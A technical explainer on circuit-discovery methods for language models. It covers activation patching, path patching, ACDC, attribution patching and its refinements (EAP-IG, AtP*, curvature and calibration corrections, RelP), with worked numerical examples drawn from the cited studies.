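### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and measures how much of the behaviour is lost, which tests whether the unit is necessary. Denoising copies a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt and measures how much of the behaviour returns, which tests whether the unit is sufficient.

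Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it detects both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head doesn't restore the completion, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores it completely, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising can therefore attribute the effects of earlier units to a later one.

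A partial recovery under denoising can also be misleading. With the swapped IOI prompt, the logit difference might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that only disrupted the model, leaving both names equally likely, would bring the difference to 0 and appear to restore half of the behaviour.

### How the corruption and the metric change the ranking

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much these choices matter. They used denoising throughout and compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding Gaussian noise to the key tokens, and replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

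In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of neighbouring MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise. Earlier work had taken this kind of result as evidence that facts are stored in particular layers. With token replacement, the peak was two to five times weaker. On some arithmetic tasks, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

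They corrupted only the second "John" in IOI, restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They compared the results with the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which has duplicate token heads that detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads that turn attention away from it and name movers that copy the other name. When the metric was the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither duplicate token head. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head.

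Noise also seems to disrupt the model's normal workings. On clean prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the two names, while noise splits the attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brings back the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

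The choice of metric matters most for heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two, the negative name movers. Logit difference detected both with either corruption, but probability missed one of them under token replacement. In the corrupted run, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head lowers that probability, but the probability can't fall below zero, so no such head can score below −0.03. The missed head scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cutoff for detection. When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detectable.

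The choice of token to corrupt also had a large effect. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John" revealed all three name movers under almost every combination of corruption method and metric. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using several sets of corrupted prompts when a task can vary in more than one way.

### Testing connections: path patching and ACDC

Overwriting a head's output changes the input to every later component, so the score combines the effects of all the head's routes to the answer. Path patching changes the activation along chosen routes only. Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI prompt but substituted one head's activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen receiver. Direct paths could pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. The model then recomputed everything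 after the receiver as usual.

They began with the logits as the receiver. Patching three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, which identified them as the name movers, and patching two others caused a large increase. Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four S-inhibition heads. They repeated this step to trace the circuit back from the answer to the prompt. Ordinary patching would have shown that an S-inhibition head matters, but not that it acts by changing where the name movers attend. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the technique into a formalism for stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

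ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, automates a similar search over single edges. It measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model G gives token t the probability p(t) and the reduced model H gives it q(t), then

D(G‖H) = sum over t of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t))

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The algorithm runs as follows:

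1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Set H to the full graph.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Overwrite the edge with its corrupted value, while all the edges removed so far keep theirs.
4. If D(G‖H) rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

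For example, with τ = 0.05 and a current divergence of 0.10, ACDC would remove an edge if doing so raised the divergence to 0.12. It would then keep the next edge if removing it raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.20.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A thousand removals that each add slightly less than τ could together add almost 1,000τ. The order of testing can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues observed on one of their tasks.

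They also report that the method misses harmful heads. When ACDC used the logit difference on IOI, it failed to recover the negative name movers, since removing a harmful head improves that metric. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but it recovered those heads only at very small thresholds. The replacement value can be just as important. On two tiny transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Zeros are a poor choice for GPT-2 on IOI, so no single replacement is best for every model. (How to choose the threshold belongs with the other selection rules, which come later.)

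### Why single ablations mislead about sets

Suppose two units, a and b, both have activation 1, and ablating a unit sets it to 0. The table shows the effects of ablation when the metric m depends on a and b in three different ways. Ablating b alone gives the same results as ablating a alone.

| Metric | Drop when removing a only | Drop when removing both | Gain when restoring a only, starting from a = b = 0 |
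|---|---|---|---|
| m = a + b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| m = max(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m = min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect only for the sum. With the maximum, either unit is enough, so each scores zero when removed alone, although removing both reduces the metric to zero. With the minimum, both units are necessary, so removing either one lowers the metric by 1, and the separate effects sum to 2, twice the joint effect. A ranking by single ablations would put the minimum pair at the top and the maximum pair at the bottom, although the joint effect is the same for both pairs.

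The last column shows that denoising has the opposite problem. It finds both units when either is enough and neither when both are necessary. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the three cases as OR, AND and ADDER gates. To tell them apart, they search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one circuit and be mislabeled.

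A search for the smallest faithful circuit tends to drop redundant units. Chen and colleagues show that such a circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate. When m = max(a, b), for example, ACDC removes whichever unit it tests first, because doing so changes nothing, and then keeps the other, because removing it would now lower m by 1. The resulting circuit is faithful but includes only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of testing.

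#### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they ablated all three name movers in the IOI circuit at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do little name copying in the intact model, had begun to copy the name instead. The researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit.

Backup heads are harder to detect than two units that do the same job in parallel. Suppose a name mover contributes a = 1 to the metric, and a backup head contributes b = 0.7 · (1 − a), which is zero while the name mover is intact. Removing only the name mover lowers the metric by 0.3, because the backup head then contributes 0.7. Removing only the backup head changes nothing. Removing both lowers the metric by 1, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. Denoising might also miss the backup head if it is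 inactive on the clean prompt and has nothing useful to restore.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates these cases to a known problem for theories that define a cause by what would have happened without it. The maximum illustrates overdetermination, where several causes are each enough on their own. A backup head illustrates preemption, where one cause acts first and stops another from acting.

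The figure of 0.7 is realistic. Heimersheim and Nanda cite it as the share of a lost effect that later layers made up in experiments reported in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). McGrath and colleagues observed this compensation in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backup units. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause, therefore can't be the whole explanation. A normalisation layer can also produce part of the compensation without any backup unit. Heimersheim and Nanda expect that the original component will usually remain visible, since 30% of a large effect is still large, but the 5% drop on IOI shows that it sometimes won't.

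#### Testing sets directly

The obvious remedy is to ablate sets of units, but there are too many sets to test them all. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each set in a sample from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the two logit differences, which should stay close if the circuit is complete. The differences stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, they found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Even this carefully studied circuit therefore leaves out some of the model's interactions.

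Restoring several units together can also have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda restored neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL together and separately, and the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, depending on the number of layers. This resembles the minimum in the last column of the table, where restoring one unit has little effect unless the other is restored too.

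### Exact for one intervention, at one run per unit

An ablation score is the actual change in the metric, with every later layer recomputed, so Kramár and colleagues use it as the reference for judging faster estimates. But it is exact only for the unit or set, replacement value, patching direction, metric and prompts used. Rankings by zero ablation and by counterfactual ablation have a correlation of only 0.59, so an estimate that predicted zero ablation perfectly could still be a poor guide to what activation patching would find. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) accordingly evaluates the patching setting along with the circuit. Some findings do hold when the setting changes. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

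The greater obstacle is that each unit needs its own forward pass. For a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, treating each token position separately. At a thousand passes per second, testing them all on a single prompt pair would take about a month, and a reliable average needs many pairs.

Discarding unpromising units first can reduce the work. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention heads with a method adapted from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts of it. It scores each head by multiplying the size of the head's weights by the difference in its activation between clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that behaves the same on both kinds of prompt gets a score close to zero. *APP* also runs a standard pruning method that doesn't use corrupted prompts, then applies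 path patching to every head that either method kept. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation for path patching by 60% to 93%.

Pruning alone wasn't a substitute for path patching. In GPT-2 small, contrastive pruning kept an average of 86% of the heads that path patching had selected, but it needed larger circuits to reach the same performance. Reducing computation by this much makes path patching practical for heads in somewhat larger models, but not for individual neurons. Even a 93% reduction would leave about 190 million runs for that one prompt in Chinchilla.

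## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching for all units from three passes through the model. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find promising units for researchers to test more rigorously.

### A straight-line estimate

Suppose a unit's activation is a on the clean prompt and a' on the counterfactual prompt. Let m(a) be the metric on the clean prompt as a function of this activation, with all later layers recomputed. Exact patching measures m(a') − m(a). The Taylor expansion of m around a is

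m(a') = m(a) + (a' − a) · g + terms in higher powers of (a' − a)

where g is the gradient of the metric at a. Attribution patching drops the higher terms, which leaves

estimated effect = (a' − a) · g

For example, if a head's output changes from (2, 1) to (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is (−1)(0.5) + (2)(−0.2) = −0.9. The estimate is exact if the gradient is constant from a to a'. Setting a' to zero gives −a · g, the product of activation and gradient that Templeton and colleagues used to rank features.

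Gradients can estimate the effect of either denoising or noising. Nanda estimated denoising by multiplying the gradient on the corrupted prompt by the change from the corrupted to the clean activation. Most later work estimates noising, using the gradient on the clean prompt. The two estimates can give the same unit very different scores, because the gradient may differ between the prompts.

### Why one backward pass is enough

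Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the output and works back through the layers. It uses the chain rule to get the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the layer after it. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has therefore computed the gradient with respect to every activation in the model. Attribution patching stores these gradients and uses them as follows:

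1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation a.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store every activation a'.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt and store every gradient g.
4. For each unit, compute (a' − a) · g.

The last step is arithmetic on stored numbers, so scoring a million units takes no more passes than scoring one. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole method takes about as much as four. Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is 30,000 times faster this way than with exact patching.

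An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers don't add in this way, because an early head's score already includes its effect through later heads.

#### Edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from component u to component v is

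score(u → v) = (a_u' − a_u) · g_v

where g_v is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. This input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so adding a vector to it has the same effect whichever component the vector came from. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges but only 445 receiving inputs: three for each of its 144 heads, one for each of its 12 MLP blocks, and one for the final output.

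By the chain rule, a node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If a head raises the metric by 1 along one edge and lowers it by 1 along another, its node score is zero, although both edges matter.

### The first tests

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand: IOI, completing a Python docstring, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They measured how well each method separated the known circuit's edges from other edges. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC with KL divergence on the third. EAP also needed far less compute, because ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests.

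The success was surprising because the individual estimates were poor. The docstring model was small enough for the researchers to patch every edge exactly, and a straight line relating the exact and estimated scores explained only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). The line's slope suggested that the estimates were about twice the real effects, although a slope fitted to such scattered points is only a rough guide. For some of the worst cases, the researchers moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value exaggerated the total change.

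Overlap with a known circuit is also a weak test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and that of the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51%. An EAP circuit can therefore contain nearly all the right components and still fail at the task because it lacks a few essential edges.

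Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two agreed closely for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. The estimates are linear approximations, which are more accurate for small changes, and patching the whole stream makes a much larger change than patching one head. The first MLP block may be a special case. Nanda suggests that it works like a second set of token embeddings, and there may be nothing meaningful halfway between two tokens.

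Attribution patching's approximation error can occasionally help. If backup heads compensate for a patched head, exact patching shows little effect, but the gradient at the starting point can still be large, so attribution patching may flag the head anyway.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Attribution patching fails badly when the metric is flat at the starting point. Suppose m(a) = min(a, 1), so the metric rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If a = 3 and a' = 0, exact patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is −3 × 0 = 0. The unit is saturated, meaning its activation is far enough above 1 that a small change doesn't affect the metric.

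Integrated gradients, a method first developed for scoring a model's inputs, avoids this by averaging the slope along the path from a to a'. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

m(a') − m(a) = (a' − a) · (average gradient on the straight line from a to a')

This is exact when the average covers the whole line. In practice, researchers average over a few points, and the result depends on which points they choose:

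| Values of a at which to measure the slope | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (attribution patching from the clean prompt) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (the counterfactual value) | 1 | −3 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 (five midpoints) | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 (five points including the clean end) | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| The whole line | 1/3 | −1 |

KL divergence causes a similar problem for EAP on every task. The divergence between the patched and intact models is zero before any patching and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. The gradient there is zero for every unit, and EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero. Because of this, Syed and colleagues had to use a different metric for each task.

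#### EAP-IG: blending the inputs

Averaging along a separate path for each unit takes even more compute than exact patching. With ten points, each unit needs ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas exact patching needs a single forward pass. Hanna and colleagues avoid this cost by moving all the units together. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings x of the clean prompt with the embeddings x' of the counterfactual, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

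score(u → v) = (a_u' − a_u) · (1/n) × sum over k = 1, ..., n of g_v at the input x' + (k/n)(x − x')

With n = 1, the only input is the clean prompt, so the method is the same as EAP. The researchers use n = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP regardless of the number of edges. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt.

In their work on feature circuits, Marks and colleagues blend activations instead of inputs. They set one layer's activations to a mixture of their clean and counterfactual values, leave the earlier layers as they are on the clean prompt, and repeat this for each layer, so the compute grows with the depth of the model.

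The two approaches can give different answers even with unlimited interpolation points. Suppose the metric is m = a × b, where a and b belong to different layers and neither affects the other. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching either one changes the metric by −1. The slope with respect to a is b. Interpolating only a's layer keeps b at 1 and gives the correct estimate for a, −1. Interpolating the input moves b from 1 to 0. If a and b change steadily with the input, b averages 0.5 and the estimate for a is −0.5, because this method splits the joint effect of −1 between the two units. Plain EAP gives −1 here, so EAP-IG does not always approximate exact patching more closely than EAP does.

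Hanna and colleagues' experiments on six tasks in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Across all edges, EAP-IG's errors were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. But on every task, its scores correlated more strongly with the exact ones than EAP's did, always above 0.8, and it was better at identifying roughly the top 50 edges.

Those top edges had a large effect on faithfulness. On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG found the edge and produced faithful circuits. It matched or beat EAP on all six tasks, leading by at least 0.2 on matching capitals to countries. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from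 exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

Including the gradient on the counterfactual prompt may matter more than following the path between the two prompts. Averaging the gradients on just the clean and counterfactual prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. Blending activations layer by layer performed about as well as blending inputs, so blending inputs seems preferable for components and edges because it takes less computation. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to reduce the effect of saturation.

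### AtP*: repairing attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for units that exact patching ranked highly but attribution patching ranked low. They traced many of these misses to two causes, designed a fix for each, and called the resulting method AtP*.

#### Recomputing the softmax

The first cause is saturation in attention. A head compares its query with the key at each position to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score relative to the others. This S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends.

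For example, suppose s = 6 on the clean prompt and the patch lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

The repair is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, one combines the query from the counterfactual prompt with the keys from the clean prompt, recomputes the attention weights, and takes

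estimated effect = sum over positions k of (w_k' − w_k) × (slope of the metric with respect to w_k)

Patching a key is more complicated because it affects the attention from every later position. Kramár and colleagues found an efficient way to compute this effect too, and correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement for attention units came from this step.

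#### GradDrop

The second cause is cancellation. A unit can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one of them can be large relative to their total. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

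GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. (Dividing by L would understate the direct effect, which is zero in the pass that blocks the unit's own layer.)

Suppose the unit in the example is in the first layer of a three-layer model, and its indirect effect runs only through the second layer. Blocking the first layer gives 0, blocking the second gives 1, and blocking the third gives 0.01. The score is (0 + 1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. This is too high, but an overestimate does less harm than an underestimate because researchers will discover the mistake when they test the unit.

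The repair needs up to L extra backward passes. It recovered some important neurons on single prompt pairs, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompts. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

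#### Checking the top of the list, and the rest

Kramár and colleagues intend all of these estimates as a first filter, to be followed by exact patching of each unit in order from the highest score down. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the units with the largest true effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than testing units in random order or patching them in groups. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated prompts, so it doesn't seem to depend on a carefully matched counterfactual.

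Testing the top of the list removes false positives but can't reveal important units further down. To look for these, the researchers patch random subsets of units. For each unit outside the top of the list, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the unit's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any unit that the filter missed. Patching more subsets can tighten the limit. With this method, researchers can judge the filter on a new model or task without testing every unit.

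### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go back to the terms that attribution patching drops. If δ = a' − a is the change in activation, then

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and it describes how the slope changes. If the activation is a single number, the Hessian term is half the second derivative times δ². If H doesn't change too abruptly along the path, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ, so for small changes the Hessian term accounts for most of the error.

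#### A warning score and a correction

The researchers use this term in two ways. First, they divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

A value close to 0 means that the estimate is probably accurate, while a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Second, they add the term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = (a' − a) · g + ½ δᵀHδ

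H is far too large to write out for a real model, but the formula uses only the vector Hδ. To get it, one computes the gradient g, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. The whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

The correction can overshoot when δ is large. For example, if m(a) = a³, a = 1 and a' = −1, the exact effect is −2. The slope at a = 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives −2 × 3 = −6. The second derivative is 6, so the correction adds ½ × 6 × 4 = 12. The corrected estimate is +6, which has the wrong sign and is twice as far from the exact effect as the uncorrected estimate.

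The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the correction at the start of each. In the example, two steps give an estimate of 0 and five give −1.68. The bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Saturation is still a problem for the one-step correction. In the attention example, R is about 4, a clear warning. But the correction only moves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, when the true change is −0.88. Where the metric is completely flat, as with min(a, 1) at a = 3, the second derivative is zero too and the correction does nothing. (Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when the estimate is exactly zero, so such a unit would still get a warning.)

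Zhang and Wang show that a simpler correction, using only the curvature of the unit's own nonlinearity, doesn't work because most of the error comes from later layers. Across three models, the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting neurons with the local value produced errors above 750%.

#### Results across models

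Zhang and Wang measured errors, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, on the five heads with the largest exact effects. The metric was the log-probability of the right answer. In the table, "facts" means completing factual statements, and the last column shows results from averaging the gradient over ten points on a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients per head |
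|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia 410M, Greater-Than | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
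| Llama 3.1 8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

The five-step correction removed most of the error on IOI in four of the five models. In Pythia 410M, a single step overshot, as in the a³ example, and more than doubled the error. Five steps reduced the error to slightly below its uncorrected value.

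On factual statements, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64%. Integrated gradients did hardly any better, even though using a separate path for each head should give the exact effect with enough points. Too few points may not fully explain the errors, since using 35 points instead of ten on IOI in Pythia 410M left the error at 18.47%. Something other than the straight-line approximation may also contribute.

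These figures describe the heads with the largest effects. Across all heads, the median error was only 4% to 7% before correction and about 1% after one step. The error for neurons varied much more, depending on whether the researchers measured them before or after the nonlinearity. Before it, the median error was 33% to 35%, and one step reduced it to 12% to 16%. After it, the median error was only 4% to 6%, and the correction hardly helped. Kramár and colleagues had measured neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason. For sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching, which left little to correct.

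#### A head that attribution patching misses

An estimation error can change a circuit, as it did for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11). On 50 IOI prompts, the head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads would have left it out. Its reliability score of 1.32 was well above the researchers' warning threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and moved the head up to 12th.

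The correction increased the number of top 20 heads shared with exact patching from 19 to 20. It did not improve agreement with exact patching on the ranking of all 144 heads (the rank correlation was 0.567, compared with 0.568 before). The correction therefore helps only with a few heads near the cutoff, where a better estimate can change which heads are included in the circuit.

#### Costs and warnings

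A researcher can save compute by correcting only the units with a high reliability score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. It was less effective in three other models, where, with a threshold of 0.3, the method corrected 7% to 19% of units and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

The score also raises many false alarms. In a test on Pythia 410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. It was much more accurate when the test excluded the quarter of units with the smallest effects, where a tiny absolute error can be a large relative error.

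The correction is only worthwhile if many units share the same passes. For a single head, it needs a forward pass and two backward passes, while exact patching needs one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a way to read off every head's correction from one shared product Hδ, with δ containing the changes in all the heads. But for head i, this product gives

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + sum over other heads j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

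Only the first term is part of the effect of patching head i alone. The others describe how that effect would change if the other heads' activations changed too, so the shared version, though it takes little compute, mixes interactions between heads into its estimate.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimates without second derivatives. Its method, Guided-AP, tests a few units exactly, which also shows how far off their estimates were. If other units have similar errors, one measurement can improve many estimates.

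#### Within one prompt

On a single prompt, the errors of different units tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the units by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and tests a small sample from each. It adds the median error of the sample to the estimate for every unit it hasn't tested. Then it uses the rest of its budget to test the units with the largest estimates exactly.

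The median works better than the mean because a few units have very large errors. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, the median is 0.03 but the mean is about 0.11, which would be too large a correction for most units.

The researchers compared this with using the same computing time only to test the units with the largest estimates. With 256 exact tests per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma 2 9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each. In two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11% to 24%. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the units with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

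Most of the gain comes from the many neurons with small effects. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so Guided-AP would help little in identifying those. It is more useful for estimating effect sizes accurately across a whole layer.

#### Across many prompts

A unit's error also tends to recur across prompts. In a GPT-2 example, the same four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Guided-AP can therefore measure each unit's average error on calibration prompts and add it to the unit's average estimate on new prompts, without exact tests on the new ones.

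For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual statements by 75% to 79%. Calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, and the rest kept their original estimates. Averaging the calibration measurements without using the gradient estimates for new prompts gave errors 6 to 15 times larger. Where the correction works, the researchers project that calibration would save more computation than it requires after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

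Calibration didn't help on every task. It showed no clear benefit on subject-verb agreement, and in Qwen2.5 7B it increased the error on IOI by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in the IOI result, because calibration tested heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and the errors there may not have been typical. Choosing each head's calibration prompts at random would remove this source of bias, but it would use more of the exact tests on heads with little effect.

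## Replacing the gradient with relevance rules and frozen nonlinearities

Most of attribution patching's error comes from nonlinear operations in the layers after the patched unit. Integrated gradients and second-order corrections address this by collecting more information about the slope. Another group of methods changes the backward pass to treat most nonlinear operations as multiplication by a constant, whose value comes from the prompt being studied. The forward pass stays the same, so every activation and logit keeps its true value.

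### Freezing a nonlinearity

Many recent language models use the nonlinear function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x) in their MLP blocks, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) lies between 0 and 1. The slope of SiLU is zero near x = −1.28, although its output there is −0.28. An ordinary backward pass therefore assigns zero relevance to the units that produced x. Freezing the nonlinearity treats σ(x) as a constant, here 0.22, so the input times the coefficient is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the full output.

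The frozen coefficient gives the exact effect of replacing x with zero, but it can be less accurate than the gradient for smaller changes. If x falls from 2 to 1, SiLU falls by 1.03. The gradient at 2 predicts a fall of 1.09, while the frozen coefficient predicts 0.88.

### The RelP rules

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined this idea with attribution patching. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a coefficient ρ instead of the gradient:

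RelP score = (a' − a) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In practice, one computes ρ by running backpropagation with these changes:

| Operation | Forward pass | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x_i / size of x | hold the size of x constant |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | hold σ(x) constant |
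| Attention | sum over positions k of A_k · v_k | hold the attention weights A_k constant |
| Gated product | g · u | halve the gradient |

Linear layers can keep their ordinary gradient. The rule for RMSNorm prevents attribution from disappearing. Scaling up the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalised result, so with the true gradient the attributions of the layer's inputs would add up to zero.

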